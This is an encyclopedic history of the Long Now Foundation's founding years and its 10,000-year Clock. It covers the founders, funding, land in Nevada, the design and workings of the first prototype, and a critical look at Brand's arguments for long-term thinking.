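# The Long Now Foundation's founding years, 1996 to 2000

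## Setting up an institution meant to last 10,000 years

The Long Now Foundation is a nonprofit organization in San Francisco that encourages people to think and take responsibility on a scale of thousands of years. Stewart Brand, a writer and publisher, and Danny Hillis, a computer designer, started it in 1996 with the musician Brian Eno and six other friends. "The long now" is Eno's phrase for a present that includes a long past and a long future, which the founders set at 10,000 years each way. To make that span feel real, they planned the Clock, a monumental mechanical device that would keep time for 10,000 years, and a companion Library that would keep information useful over centuries. By the end of 2000, they had a working prototype of the Clock in London's Science Museum, a book by Brand and mountain land in Nevada.

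They also had to invent the organization that would look after all this. Brand (1998) told the website Edge, in *The Clock of the Long Now*, that Doug Carlston, a software publisher on the first board, had warned that this might be the hardest design job of all.

### The founders

Hillis made his name with very fast computers. As a doctoral student at MIT, he proposed a machine with 65,536 processors working at once, when the few parallel computers in existence typically had between two and eight. He founded Thinking Machines in 1983 to build it, and the first Connection Machine followed in 1985. Its customers included NASA and the Los Alamos National Laboratory, according to Standage (2001), in *Rethinking Machines*, a profile for The Economist. Hillis left the company in 1994 and later became a fellow at Walt Disney Imagineering, which designs Disney's theme parks. He told Levy (1999),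 in *Clock of Ages*, a Newsweek article, that years of worrying about nanoseconds had left him doubting that the world needed more speed.

Brand had a record of starting things that other people then joined. In 1968 he founded the Whole Earth Catalog, a guide to tools and ideas for the counterculture. He also campaigned for a photograph of the whole Earth from space, which he credits with setting off the ecology movement. He later co-founded the WELL, an early online community, and Global Business Network (GBN), a consultancy that helped large organizations think through possible futures. GBN had 61 multinational clients in 1998, and Brand said most of them treated 20 years as the deep future.

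Eno, a British musician, record producer and artist, supplied the vocabulary. A Long Now Foundation statement from autumn 1998 lists the other six founding directors: Kevin Kelly, executive editor of Wired magazine; Peter Schwartz, chairman of GBN; Carlston, co-founder of Broderbund Software; Mitchell Kapor, founder of the software company Lotus; Esther Dyson, who ran the computer industry newsletter Release 1.0; and Paul Saffo of the Institute for the Future, a forecasting group. Nearly all of them worked in or around the computer business. Wylie (1999), in *Millennium Clock takes the long view*, thought it was no coincidence that people who had sped up everyone's lives were now building a slow clock. Brand replied that the project was more a way of restoring balance than a penance.

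### A shrinking future

When Hillis was a child, people talked about what would happen by the year 2000. Thirty years later they were still talking about the same date, so he complained that the future had been "shrinking by one year per year" for his whole life. In the same text, which the 1998 statement dates to 1993, he proposed a mechanical clock on the scale of Stonehenge that would tick once a year, with a cuckoo that came out every millennium.

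Hillis (1995) developed the idea fully in *The Millennium Clock*, an essay for Wired in which he blamed the shrinking on two things. The three zeros of 2000 made the year a convenient limit, so people could ignore whatever came after it. Change was also speeding up. Graphs of population, carbon dioxide, internet addresses and computer memory per dollar all seemed to shoot upward just after the turn of the century, toward what he called the Singularity, a point past which accelerating technology makes the future unpredictable. He told Remnick (1997), for the New Yorker article *The Next Magic Kingdom, Future Perfect*, that people who think in five-year leaps give up on problems such as hunger and literacy because the problems look impossible on that scale.

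Hillis based all this on his impression of the people around him and cited no survey or other measurement. His two explanations also lead to different predictions. If the round number was to blame, the problem would largely end on 1 January 2000, as Hillis half expected. He told Remnick that after the party people would feel they had a blank sheet of paper and would start to think further ahead. If accelerating technology was to blame, getting past the date would change little. The foundation seems to have moved toward the second view. *The Foundation*, a Long Now statement of purpose that Brand updated in March 2002, quotes Hillis's text but replaces the millennium with "an ever-shortening future" as the barrier to get past.

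The year Hillis first thought of the Clock is uncertain. An archived copy of Wikipedia's *Clock of the Long Now* gives 1986, and other accounts give 1989. Hillis placed the idea sometime in the 1990s when he recalled it in 2016 for Web of Stories' *The Clock of the Long Now*. He also remembered first writing his thoughts down in the summer between Thinking Machines and Disney, which would mean 1994 at the earliest. The best-supported date is 1993, which the foundation was using in its own papers by 1998, though the discrepancy with Hillis's memory remains.

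The essay's date is also unclear. The foundation's online copy is dated 16 February 1995, but the finished text must be later, because Hillis describes a dinner with Jonas Salk, the developer of the polio vaccine, and Salk's death a few weeks afterward. Salk died in June 1995. The date on Wired's website is 6 December 1995. An earlier draft may well have existed, since Hillis and his friends were discussing the essay by email in 1994, according to a timeline by the Long Now Foundation (2017).

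### The oaks of New College

Hillis's example of people who thought centuries ahead was the dining hall of New College, Oxford. He said that the hall's builder planted oaks in 1386 so that carpenters could replace its beams, and that carpenters used the oaks to do so in the 19th century. Hillis heard the story from Brand, who had heard it in the 1970s from the anthropologist Gregory Bateson. In Bateson's version, which Brand recorded in *The Beams of New College*, each college forester told the next for five hundred years to leave those oaks alone. Hillis gave different dates when he spoke to Remnick, placing the original beams in the 16th century and the repair only several years earlier.

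Muffett's *The beams in the roof of New College, Oxford* reproduces a different account from the college's archivist. In 1859 the students told the fellows that the hall roof needed repair. In 1862 the senior fellow, on a tour of the college's estates, had the largest oaks in two Buckinghamshire forests cut down for new beams. The college had owned those forests only since 1441, 55 years after the supposed planting. Nobody had set the trees aside for the hall. As was ordinary practice, foresters there cut hazel and ash for poles every 20 to 25 years and let the oaks among them grow for 150 years or more, until they were big enough for major construction. The archivist, Jennifer Thorp, called the popular tale a "myth" in 2008, according to the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell.

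The roof that the Victorians replaced dated from 1786, not the Middle Ages. British History Online's *New College* records that the college renewed the roof that year, before the architect Gilbert Scott designed its successor of 1865. Atlas Obscura's *Oak Beams, New College Oxford*, which the foundation helped to produce, reports that the builders of 1786 used pitch pine, apparently because they could not get oak of the right size. This fits poorly with the legend, because the college did not have its great oaks the first time it is known to have needed them.

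Hillis conceded in 2016 that the story "may be apocryphal", so it is not evidence that a 14th-century builder planned for the 19th century. But an owner that stays in place for centuries and manages its woods in the normal way will sometimes have large trees when it needs them, as Atlas Obscura points out. That may be the more useful lesson for people designing an institution, because it depends on continuity and routine upkeep rather than on anyone foreseeing the needs of a particular roof.

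### From a clock to a foundation

Hillis had already concluded in the essay that people were a greater danger to a very old clock than rust or power supply, because they scrap what no longer matters to them and eventually destroy what matters enough to become a symbol. One answer was to hide the Clock. The magician Teller went further and suggested building nothing and making a convincing documentary about the Clock being built and hidden. Brand thought about the organization that would take care of it. According to the foundation's timeline, he reasoned that if a clock could catch people's attention, an institution would have to hold it. Hillis remembered Brand putting it more practically, telling him that he would need help and that they would have to make a foundation.

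Brand incorporated the new nonprofit in 1996 under the name Clock/Library. The year is certain, but in his 1998 interview he gave the month as June, while reference works now give the date as 4 January. The two dates may belong to different events, perhaps the registration with the state and the board's first meeting, which took place that year in Sausalito, California.

According to both the 1998 statement and Brand's interview, Schwartz proposed the span of 10,000 years. He wanted the group to look as far forward as the end of the last Ice Age lay behind them, when people in the Middle East were taking up farming, which led to towns and then cities. Brand added that each decade brings more change than the last on the computer industry's exponential curves, so even the next ten years look unknowable. The Clock would count every year the same, so the future would seem as long as the past.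 The figure may not have originated with Schwartz, however. Hillis also used it in his essay, with the age of the oldest pots as his yardstick, and in 2016 he explained it without mentioning Schwartz. The timeline dates Schwartz's suggestion to 1995, the year the essay came out, so Hillis could have taken the figure from him. The number expresses an attitude, and nothing in the argument shows that anyone can plan for the year 12000.

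Eno named the Clock before he named the foundation. Hillis's essay already credits him with the name "The Clock of the Long Now". The organization took its present name in 1997, at a board meeting in Aspen, Colorado, and Long Now Foundation's *The 10,000 Year Clock* credits Eno with that name too. Eno's idea, in the words of the foundation's current website, was that the present moment "grows out of the past and is a seed for the future". Brand reasoned that people feel responsible for what happens now, so anyone who can stretch "now" beyond a single lifetime will feel responsible for more.

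The founders also began to write years with five digits, as in 01998. Companies were then spending heavily to fix computers that could not handle the change from 1999 to 2000, and the extra zero guards against the same fault in the year 10000. The format is a joke, but it also reminds readers of the foundation's time scale whenever they see a date.

Their rules of conduct were nearly as brief. The board formalized a set of principles at its first meeting, and the Long Now Foundation's *Guidelines* lists seven, none longer than a short sentence. The foundation should serve the long view "and the long viewer", foster responsibility, reward patience and use its own longevity. "Mind mythic depth" means making things that people will tell stories about, which is why the founders wanted a remarkable building in a remarkable place. "Ally with competition" means working with rivals. The remaining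 guideline is "Take no sides".

*the long now*, the Long Now Foundation's current version of the list, changes "Take no sides" to "Consider All Sides" and leaves the others as they were, except for dropping the phrase about the long viewer. Taking no sides means staying out of disputes, and an organization that hopes to outlive every present government and party has good reason to do so, given what Hillis had written about the fate of symbols. The new wording requires only that the foundation hear each side fairly, so it can still take a position afterward. That gives it less protection, but it is probably a more honest rule for this group, since the foundation now describes long-term thinking as "a planetary imperative" and people who believe that will not be neutral about everything.

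The foundation does not claim to have a theory of how institutions survive. Its longtime executive director, Rose, studied old organizations such as family-run hotels, and in *How to Create an Institution That Lasts 10,000 Years* he described the lessons so far as "nascent bits and pieces".

### Staff, money and land

Alexander Rose was the foundation's first employee. Brand had known him since Rose was a child, and the board hired him at the 1997 Aspen meeting to manage the Clock project. Rose built the first website, and the foundation took a small office in the Presidio, a former army base in San Francisco. In 1998 the federal and state tax authorities granted the foundation nonprofit status, which exempts it from income tax and lets donors deduct their gifts. By that autumn Rose was executive director with two staff under him. Some of the equipment was donated, including the design program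 AutoCAD, which the software company Autodesk gave in May 1998, according to an early foundation wish list.

Disney and GBN, which employed Hillis and Brand, bore much of the early cost. Brand said in November 1998 that Disney had been paying for Hillis's time and GBN for his own. Levy wrote three months later that Disney did not fund the project and merely tolerated Hillis's part in it. Both accounts can be true, since Disney could pay Hillis's salary without giving the project money, but Brand's better explains who paid for the time spent on it. Both companies also had reasons to support the work. Disney thought it might one day want a big clock at its Epcot park, if a corporate sponsor turned up, and GBN hoped to extend its own thinking further into the future.

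Brand said in the same interview that the group had funding for the prototype, plus $100,000 from various donors to set up the office and hire people. Levy valued the prototype at half a million dollars. On those figures, the founders had put perhaps five times as much into the first machine as into the institution, which Carlston expected to be the harder task. Hillis has since said that his friend Jacqui Safra offered to pay for the prototype, although Levy wrote of several personal benefactors.

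The foundation next looked for land. Brand distrusted cities as a site for the Clock because they change fast and are targets in wartime, while a barren desert changes little and feels timeless to visitors. In 1998 the foundation still planned to build in a city first, for visibility, and in the desert afterward. That year Roger Kennedy, a former director of the National Park Service who soon joined the board, suggested looking near Great Basin National Park in eastern Nevada. Brand telephoned a local realtor, David Tilford, and asked for high desert with steep ledges. "At first I thought they were nuts," Tilford told O'Brian (1999), in *Millennium Clock Finds Home*, and he looked Brand up on the internet before going further.

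In 1999 the foundation bought 180.3 acres on Mount Washington from National Treasure Mines. The Long Now Foundation (1999) described the property as eleven mining claims dating back to 1916, mostly covered by bristlecone pines, a species whose oldest trees live for nearly 5,000 years. Three donors from the technology business made the purchase possible: Kapor's foundation, Sun Microsystems co-founder Bill Joy, and the family of Jay Walker, who founded the travel site Priceline. Standage, writing in March 2001, dated the sale to the year before, but it was already reported in 1999. According to a later article from the Long Now Foundation, it needed the mineral rights to excavate chambers for the Clock inside the cliff, not for mining.

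The Clock's site was still undecided after the purchase of the mountain. In the summer of 1999 Rose told a reporter for *In Nevada, clock may mark the passing of millenniums* that much would depend on whether local people welcomed it, and the founders presented their plan to county officials that September. Brand (2003) reported in *The Mountain and the Clock* that the board was still asking whether the mountain was the right place. The full-size Clock eventually went to Texas. The Nevada land is now a preserve, where researchers have recorded the weather and soil among the bristlecones since 2012, according to Heggli, Keats and Csank (2026) in *Art & Science at the Nevada Bristlecone Preserve*.

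### Who runs it in 2026

The board has nine members again, as it did at the start. Long Now Foundation's *Board* lists Brand, Eno and Kelly from the founding group, and Hillis is now emeritus. The chair is Mick Costigan, who leads a futures team at the software company Salesforce. Long Now Foundation's *Mick Costigan* records that he moved to San Francisco in 2007 to work at GBN, so the board still draws directors from the old consultancy. Around the start of 2025 the foundation appointed Rebecca Lendl as executive director and Patrick Dowd as board president, and called this its first transition between generations. Dowd has since left the board.

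The foundation's money has grown well beyond the $100,000 of 1998. Tax filings in ProPublica's *Long Now Foundation* show revenue of $4.76 million in 2023, 58 percent of it from contributions, and expenses of $4.85 million. The foundation ended that year with net assets of about $11.5 million. It paid its senior staff but not its directors, though Brand had drawn $24,000 a year as president from 2015 to 2018. Anyone can now become a member, starting at $12 a month.

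## Designing and building the first clock

While Brand set up the foundation, Hillis worked on the Clock. He started from five principles, which he refined in discussion with the other founders. The Long Now Foundation put them on its early website:

- Longevity: with occasional maintenance, the Clock should show the correct time for the next 10,000 years.
- Maintainability: people should be able to maintain it with Bronze Age technology.
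- Transparency: people should be able to work out how it operates by inspecting it closely.
- Evolvability: people should be able to improve it over time.
- Scalability: the same design should work at any size, from a tabletop model to a monument.

More practical rules followed from these. The Clock should go slowly, stay clean and dry, and include its own manual. It should withstand earthquakes and well-meaning visitors, and it should not tempt thieves. Hillis also wanted to avoid sliding friction, which was a reason to avoid gears from the start.

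### Choosing the parts

Every clock needs power, a source of timing, a way to convert that timing into days or months, and a display. Hillis listed the options for each and wrote a short objection beside most of them.

Hillis rejected atomic power because later generations might be unable to repair it or see how it worked. Solar panels were too hard to maintain, wind and running water would expose the mechanism to weather and damp, and geothermal heat and the tides would not work at tabletop size. Daily temperature changes had none of these drawbacks. According to Levy, Hillis's first scheme drew energy from them through a metal rod that expanded and contracted. But he came to prefer winding by hand because it "fosters responsibility". Brand and Rose likewise told reporters that people would stop caring about a clock that ran without them. A hand-wound clock stops, however, if people forget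 to wind it.

Hillis considered 22 sources of timing and found a fault in every one. Atomic and quartz oscillators were too high-tech. A pendulum drifts, though it keeps going in any weather. The noon Sun stays accurate over the centuries, but clouds can hide it for days. He decided to combine two imperfect timers, using the Sun whenever it was visible to correct a slow mechanical oscillator. Engineers call this arrangement a phase-locked loop.

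*Time in the 10,000-Year Clock* (Hillis, Seaman and colleagues, 2011) gives figures for the version now under construction in Texas. Its pendulum may drift by up to 0.8 seconds a day, or about five minutes a year, and the clock counts time in five-minute steps. If sunlight reaches the detector before the clock reads noon, the clock is slow and adds a step. If the light arrives late, the clock is fast and drops one. It makes at most one correction a day, so after a long dark spell it needs 12 sunny days to recover each hour of drift. It could recover from more than a century of overcast skies, but once the drift passed 12 hours, it would settle on the right time and the wrong date.

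Hillis chose mechanical digital logic to convert the timing into other units, which meant building a computer out of pins and levers. Gears can only approximate awkward numbers such as the length of a lunar month, and printing the display in advance would take 10,000 years' worth of calendar pages. He admitted that he had thought least about the display. Clock hands seemed fragile, and visitors might pocket the pieces of a display made of balls in holes. He had no objection to rotating rings, and the prototype uses them.

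### How the first prototype works

The first prototype has no case, so a visitor can see all the main parts. Two weights power the clock as they corkscrew down towers on either side, and someone has to wind them back up every few days. An escapement, the part that releases a clock's energy in small steps, passes this power to a torsional pendulum. Its three 22-pound tungsten bobs hang from a metal ribbon and twist slowly back and forth instead of swinging. The clock ticks once every 30 seconds to reduce wear, according to the Science Museum's label. At that rate, it would still tick about 10.5 billion times in 10,000 years.

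The pendulum also triggers the calculation. Five serial bit-adders each make one turn every hour, according to Smith (2000) in Software Development Magazine. Each adder calculates one of the quantities on the dial.

Hillis's patent for the device, *Bit serial mechanical adder*, is available on Google Patents. An adder keeps a running total and adds a fixed number to it on every turn. When the total becomes too large for the available digits, the overflow moves the display forward. The remainder stays in the adder and counts toward the next step.

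The total is in binary, so every digit is 0 or 1. Each digit has a lever with a pin that can sit in either of two positions, and a fixed pin beside it holds the matching digit of the number to be added. A slider passes over the digits from the smallest to the largest, as in ordinary column addition. At each digit, it starts one notch along if the previous digit carried a 1, then moves one notch for each pin that stands for 1. Its position is a count of ones, from zero to three. If the count is one or three, the slider leaves the lever at 1; otherwise it leaves it at 0. If the count is two or three, it carries a 1 to the next digit.

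As an illustration, suppose that the adder for the Moon has 32 binary digits and overflows once each lunar month. Hillis's design notes give the month as 29.5305882 days, which is 708.734 hours. The adder overflows at 2^32, or 4,294,967,296, so the number to add each hour is:

2^32 ÷ 708.734 ≈ 6,060,054.39

The pins can hold only a whole number, so the adder uses 6,060,054. It overflows after 709 hours in each of the first three months, and the accumulated remainders then shorten the fourth month to 708 hours. The average stays very close to the true figure.

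The patent states that rounding errors do not accumulate, which is true of the remainders but not of the fixed number. Dropping the 0.39 leaves the Moon display about half a day slow after 20,000 years. With 28 digits instead of 32, the error would be nearly eight days. Smith reports that the clock's digital system is precise to one day in 20,000 years, which only the 32-digit version would achieve in this example. This claim can only describe the calculation, because one day in 20,000 years is about 0.012 seconds a day, and even the Texas pendulum may drift by more than 60 times that.

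The length of the month is a larger source of error than the rounding. Because the Earth's rotation is slowing, Hillis and colleagues expect the lunar month to average 29.5305702 solar days over the next 10,000 years. A clock using the older figure would be about two days out by the end. (The patent prints the month as 29.5303882 days, probably a misprint, which would put the Moon out by about 25 days.) The slowing is also hard to predict, and they estimate that the count of solar days could be off by 37 in either direction, more than a lunar month.

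The patent rejects gears because an accurate train would need a very large number of teeth. The Texas clock still uses gear trains for its astronomical displays, and the published ratio for the lunar month would be off by only about two hours after 10,000 years. Saturn's displayed position would be off by roughly 40 degrees. Gears can therefore drive much of the astronomical display, but each ratio needs its own compromise. With an adder, a builder can improve the precision by adding levers, and a later keeper could correct the lunar month by changing a few pins.

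The clock's dial shows the year in five digits, the position of the Sun, the phase of the Moon and the stars in the local sky. Its slowest part follows the wobble of the Earth's axis, which repeats about every 26,000 years.

The clock also has to allow for the equation of time, the difference between sundial time and clock time, which varies through the year. In mid-February, a sundial reads 11:46 when a watch reads noon, and in early November the sundial is ahead by about as much. The difference comes from the Earth's elliptical orbit and tilted axis. Clockmakers in the early 18th century corrected for it with a cam, a flat shaped piece that turned once a year while a follower traced its edge. A flat cam applies the same correction every year, but the correction needed changes over thousands of years.

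Hillis's version is a solid column that also turns once a year, while the follower climbs from the year 2000 to the year 12000. According to the Long Now Foundation, the engineer Stewart Dickson made the computer model, and the team 3D-printed it and cast it in bronze. Royal Museums Greenwich's *Equation of Time Cam* records an example 15 centimetres tall, weighing 2.7 kilograms. Its curves make it look rather like a human torso.

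The cam can hold only a prediction of the Earth's rotation. If the Earth slowed more than expected, the follower would eventually read the correction for the wrong part of the year. The Texas clock is designed to search across the range of possible dates 12 times a year until it detects the Sun. One unknown is the effect of melting ice. Hillis said in Physics Today's *Time for the future* (2012) that it would make the Earth spin faster, but his own paper correctly states that it lengthens the day by moving water away from the poles.

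### Three years of building

Hillis showed his colleagues a working model of the binary computer at the 1997 design meeting. That summer he and Kiersten Muenchinger, an engineer on the project, tried timing the clock with rolling objects. CircuitousRoot's *The Rolling Ball Web* shows some of the tracks, machined from solid aluminum for a tungsten ball. The tracks follow a cycloid, a curve on which a ball takes the same time to reach the bottom wherever it starts. The balls lost too much height where the channels met, so the team abandoned the approach.

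The next candidate was a pendulum based on the work of the 17th-century scientist Christiaan Huygens. By May 1998 the team expected to use a torsional pendulum instead, but they finished the Huygens version to learn from it, according to the Long Now Foundation's build record. The first torsional pendulum followed in October. After one push it ran for about 24 hours, with each cycle taking 40 seconds. In November the team tested a long lens that focused the noon Sun into a slot to trigger the correction.

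They were also still deciding what the clock should look like. The Long Now Foundation kept sketches of an "Object" in a case like a grandfather clock's and an "Altar" with its parts exposed. The finished machine is much closer to the Altar. Rose shared the design work with Hillis, Elizabeth Woods drew the parts, and David Munro designed and built the escapement with General Precision Corp. Rand Machine Works made and assembled almost everything else.

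The founders had hoped to finish much sooner. On 11 January 1999, Connor reported in The Independent, in *Site sought for giant clock designed to last 10,000 years*, that the prototype would be ready within weeks. Brand told him they had been invited to present it at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Switzerland, at the end of the month. Cornwell later wrote in Times Higher Education that a prototype was unveiled there, but Levy wrote at the time of the meeting that Hillis was bringing "pieces of the prototype". In May, Wylie reported that the foundation had finished the clock that week.

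The build record supports Levy. In late April the team had only just assembled the whole machine as a computer model, and on 11 May Munro was still making parts for the escapement. Wylie had probably heard about the stack of adders, which the Long Now Foundation photographed that week. Hillis may well have shown some parts at Davos, but he had no complete clock to unveil.

### The first night and after

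The British had offered a place for the clock in London's Millennium Dome for New Year's Eve, and others had suggested Times Square. Rose preferred a quiet ceremony. The clock first ticked in San Francisco moments before midnight on 31 December 1999, according to David Rooney, the Science Museum's curator of time. The date changed from 01999 to 02000 and the bell struck twice, presumably once for each millennium.

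That showed that the parts worked together and that the calendar could handle the new year. It did not test endurance, because the clock had been running for only minutes. The clock's long-term accuracy depends on the solar correction, which nobody could test at midnight. The rest of the case that the clock could run for 10,000 years relied on calculation and the known properties of the materials.

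The clock then went to London as the last exhibit in the Science Museum's new gallery, Making the Modern World, which the Queen opened in 2000. Most early reports give the clock's height as eight feet, but the Science Museum Group's *First prototype of the "Clock of the Long Now"* estimates 2,743 millimetres, or nine feet. The same record estimates the weight at 181 kilograms, about 400 pounds, and the depth at only 10 centimetres. The depth must be wrong for a machine built around a stack of wheels, so the weight may also be unreliable.

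Krieger (2002) reported in *Telling Time Piece* that the clock often stopped in the museum because busy staff forgot to wind it, and each time somebody had to restart it completely. "The real issue is not engineering but human," Rose told Krieger. The science-fiction writer Gregory Benford, a friend of Hillis, had predicted in 1999 that the clock would break or that vandals would damage it long before the year 12000, but forgetfulness stopped it in less than two years. This is the best evidence from the prototype's early life, and it counts against relying on people for power, even if winding does make them care.

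Hillis's rule requires only that people be able to maintain the clock with Bronze Age technology, and the prototype meets it for routine care but not for every repair. People could clean the clock, wind it and refit its parts with simple tools. But the ribbon that holds the pendulum is elinvar, an alloy whose springiness hardly changes with temperature, and the bobs are tungsten. No Bronze Age smith could have made either metal. If the ribbon broke, a bronze replacement might work, but the clock would keep worse time and need more correction from the Sun. The museum's record lists the materials as bronze, steel and "metal (unknown)", which suggests that a future repairer would need the manual as well as a close look.

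### The full-size clock in Texas

In 1999 Rose said that the full Clock should take centuries to build, like a cathedral, because a project that one generation finishes matters only to that generation, according to *In Nevada, clock may mark the passing of millenniums*. By 2012 Hillis was promising to see it built in his lifetime. Funding had improved the prospects. Smith had put the cost of a 60-foot clock in Nevada at $20 million, which the foundation still had to raise. Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, became the main backer of a larger clock inside a mountain in West Texas, which Fortune (2018) said cost $42 million. *Constructing the Clock of the Long Now* (Burke, 2026) cites Wired for a figure of $57 million, which may be roughly the same sum in Australian dollars, since Burke was writing for an Australian engineering magazine.

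The Texas clock solves the winding problem differently. Hillis realized that the clock could keep track of the time without displaying it, which he called a big breakthrough. Heat from the Sun keeps the pendulum going, so the clock no longer loses the time when nobody visits. Visitors still wind the dials forward until they reach the present. It is less clear how long the clock could run alone. The aim in the 2011 paper was up to 10,000 years, while the Long Now Foundation's current description gives 500.

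Visitors will also power the bells. Each day, a mechanical computer, which Hillis designed with help from Eno, changes the order in which the ten bells ring. Ten bells can ring in 3,628,800 orders, enough for a new one every day for about 9,935 years.

Workers finished boring the 500-foot shaft in 2011 and began assembling the large parts underground in 2018. That year, Rose expected about another year of installation and a year of commissioning before visitors could come, according to GeekWire. The bells rang for the first time in 2022. As of 2026, the foundation says the clock is "still being assembled".

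## Making the case for long-term responsibility: Brand's book and the Library

A 10,000-year clock is of little use unless it changes how people think, and Brand set out to explain why it might. He published *The Clock of the Long Now* in 1999, while the first prototype was still in parts. A reviewer noted in The Seattle Times' *Keeping Track Of Time* (1999) that only a few chapters deal with the Clock and the Library. In the rest, Brand argues for taking the long view. The reviewer thought the essays did not add up to a complete statement of the idea, but Brand's main argument is fairly easy to follow.

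### From a short "now" to a long one

Brand began by complaining that civilization was developing a "pathologically short attention span". The Long Now Foundation suggested four causes in its 1998 statement: accelerating technology, markets that reward quick returns, politicians who look only to the next election, and people doing several things at once. The length of "now" also varies with people's work. Dyson put it at a day on the stock exchange, a season in fashion and a decade in demographics (quoted in Castelluccio, 1999, *Measuring Our Escape Velocity as We Exit the 20th Century*). Brand thought it was about a week for most people.

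Brand believed that people feel responsible for what happens "now", so he wanted them to think of "now" as a longer period. He doubted that urging them to do so would be enough. When a problem is hard to solve, he wrote, the designer should reframe it, and an impressive enough clock might reframe time. He hoped for wider effects too, telling Edge that once people were comfortable asking what they wanted for the world in 10,000 years, they would probably also do other things, such as putting more money into schools.

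That last step matters most, and Brand had the least evidence for it. One of his best examples even counts against it. The GI Bill of 1944 gave American veterans college tuition and cheap home loans. By Brand's figures, it cost $14.5 billion and brought in eight times as much in taxes over the next 20 years. But in a passage that the reviewer L. W. Milam quoted, Brand conceded that the older veterans who pushed for it acted from gratitude and a sense of justice, not "profound forethought". The case shows that investing in the next generation can pay off, but it also suggests that people will do so without thinking in millennia if they feel they owe something to those who come just after them.

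Other reviewers doubted that anyone could create the symbol. Ted Daniels, who studied millennial movements, wrote in *A Mellow Manifesto* (1999) that he could hardly think of a project that had set out to be mythic and succeeded. He thought the Eiffel Tower and the Statue of Liberty might be exceptions, but were too young to judge. The physicist and Nobel laureate P. W. Anderson made a sharper objection in *Lift buttons, libraries and the Bible Belt* (1999). He argued that monuments get their meaning from the cultures that build them, and that later groups can give them a quite different one, as modern cults have done with Stonehenge. Brand gave Smith a partial answer to this when he said that Stonehenge is "only evocative", while the Clock would explain itself. A visible mechanism and a manual could tell a stranger how the Clock works, but they would do less to preserve the reason for building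 it, so Anderson's objection stands unless an institution survives to explain that reason.

### Did the photographs start a movement?

Brand's main evidence that an image can change how people think was the photograph of the whole Earth. In February 1966, after taking hallucinogens, he wondered why nobody had seen one. He printed several hundred buttons asking the question and sold them to students for 25 cents each. He also mailed them to members of Congress and to American and Soviet scientists, according to the historian Neil Maher in *Neil Maher on Shooting the Moon*. Brand told Edge in 1998 that the image "set in motion the ecology movement" and that there had not really been one before. He wanted the Clock to change how people think about time in the same way. In *Time can wait*, a mostly friendly review, Deveson (1999) found the comparison "forceful and persuasive".

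The timing gives some support to the idea that pictures of the Earth from space influenced the environmental movement. The Apollo 8 astronauts took *Earthrise*, which shows the Earth above the Moon's surface, in December 1968, and the first Earth Day followed on 22 April 1970. In *The Prehistory of Earth Day*, the historian Adam Rome calls the movement still "inchoate" in the 1960s. The astronomer Fred Hoyle predicted in 1948 that a photograph of the Earth from outside would let loose a powerful new idea. In 1970 he observed that conservationists had been saying the same things for years, and that the public had started to listen just as people first went into space. Poole (2014), in *What Was Whole about the Whole Earth*, quotes Hoyle and several historians who also think the pictures had a powerful effect.

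But environmental concern predated *Earthrise*. Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring*, a 1962 book about pesticides, sold a million copies in two years, according to Harvard Gazette's *How Earth Day moved environmentalism front and center* (2020). The Sierra Club had already fought dams in Dinosaur National Monument and the Grand Canyon, according to the history magazine Origins. Rome argues in *Give Earth a Chance* that the movement owed much to the other events of the 1960s. Its slogan, "Give Earth a Chance", was adapted from the antiwar "Give Peace a Chance".

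Pictures of the whole Earth did not always have much effect, either. A military satellite called DODGE took one in color in August 1967. National Geographic and a major newspaper printed it, but Poole reports that it made little impact compared with the Apollo pictures. This is only weak evidence, because it was a low-resolution television image. The sharp, fully lit photograph that most people now have in mind, Apollo 17's *Blue Marble*, dates from December 1972, more than two and a half years after the first Earth Day. Marchers on that day carried drawings and paintings of the whole Earth because, according to Maher, no photograph of it existed. He overlooks the DODGE picture, but the marchers' use of drawings and paintings still counts against Brand.

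Maher argues more convincingly in Scientific American's *Earth Day in the Artemis era* that the environmental movement adopted the photographs of Earth as it grew, partly because NASA used them to publicize its research on the ozone hole and climate change. By the 1990s they were everywhere at environmental demonstrations. The photographs probably gave an existing cause an emblem and may have widened its appeal, but they did not start it. If the Clock works the same way, it will mostly help people who are already campaigning for the long term. It also has a smaller audience. Television carried the view from Apollo 8 around the world on Christmas Eve, but the Clock is inside a remote mountain, and most people will know it only from pictures and stories.

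### Pace layers

The book's most widely used idea explains how a society can change quickly and still hold together. Brand divides civilization into six layers, from fastest to slowest: fashion, commerce, infrastructure, governance, culture and nature. "Fast learns, slow remembers," he wrote in the chapter on these layers, which the foundation has republished as *Pace Layers*.

Fashion tries out many things, most of them useless, and commerce picks up some of them, as carmakers do with their annual models. Historic preservation is an example of a slow layer steadying a fast one. In the mid-20th century, groups such as the National Trust campaigned to protect old buildings. Shops could still change hands quickly, but developers could no longer demolish the buildings as quickly. Brand thought societies get into trouble when one layer forces its pace on another. Commerce destroys forests and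 fisheries if governments let it set the pace for nature, and Soviet planners tried to run everything in five-year steps.

The model began with buildings. In the early 1970s the architect Frank Duffy described commercial buildings as four layers: a shell that lasts perhaps 50 years, services such as wiring that last about 15, interior fittings that last five to seven, and furniture that may move every month. Brand expanded these to six in his 1994 book *How Buildings Learn*. He took the idea that a forest absorbs shocks because its parts change at different speeds from the ecologists C. S. Holling and R. V. O'Neill. A pine needle changes within a year, and the whole forest changes over a thousand years. According to *Pace Layers Thinking*, an account of a talk by Saffo and Brand (2015), Brand drew the diagram of civilization in 1996 after talking to Eno, who persuaded him to change "Art"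 to "Fashion" and "Government" to "Governance".

Anyone can check Duffy's lifetimes against real buildings, but Brand offered no such measurements for civilization. "This is a data free document," he told a questioner at the 2015 talk. The science-fiction writer Bruce Sterling, in *Pace Layers*, calls the model "a form of Californian mysticism" that nobody can falsify or quantify, though he uses it because its results seem sensible. Sterling also puts infrastructure below governance, reversing Brand's order, and the model gives no way to decide which order is right. Nature is also an awkward choice for the slowest layer, since Brand's own examples of its power include earthquakes and a volcanic eruption, which are quick. Deveson, who liked the Clock, thought the scheme read more like a personal statement by people from the New York avant-garde than a worked-out theory.

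The French historian Fernand Braudel had a similar idea, backed by much more research. He distinguished events from economic cycles lasting decades and from the *longue durée*, the slow history of centuries. *Time, Bits, and Nickel* (Momméja, 2024) draws the parallel without claiming that Brand borrowed from Braudel. Pace layers are useful to planners as a reminder to ask which parts of a system should change slowly. But they do not justify Brand's assurance, in the same chapter, that society can usually absorb runaway change, even the Singularity.

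### Eno's moral argument

Eno made the case from conscience in his essay *The Big Here and Long Now*, which starts with a housewarming party in New York in 1978. The multimillion-dollar apartment was at the top of a grim building with two drunks on the steps. When Eno asked the hostess about the neighborhood, she laughed and told him that was "outside". He called this attitude the Small Here, and he saw a matching Short Now in a city where nobody seemed to plan even two years ahead.

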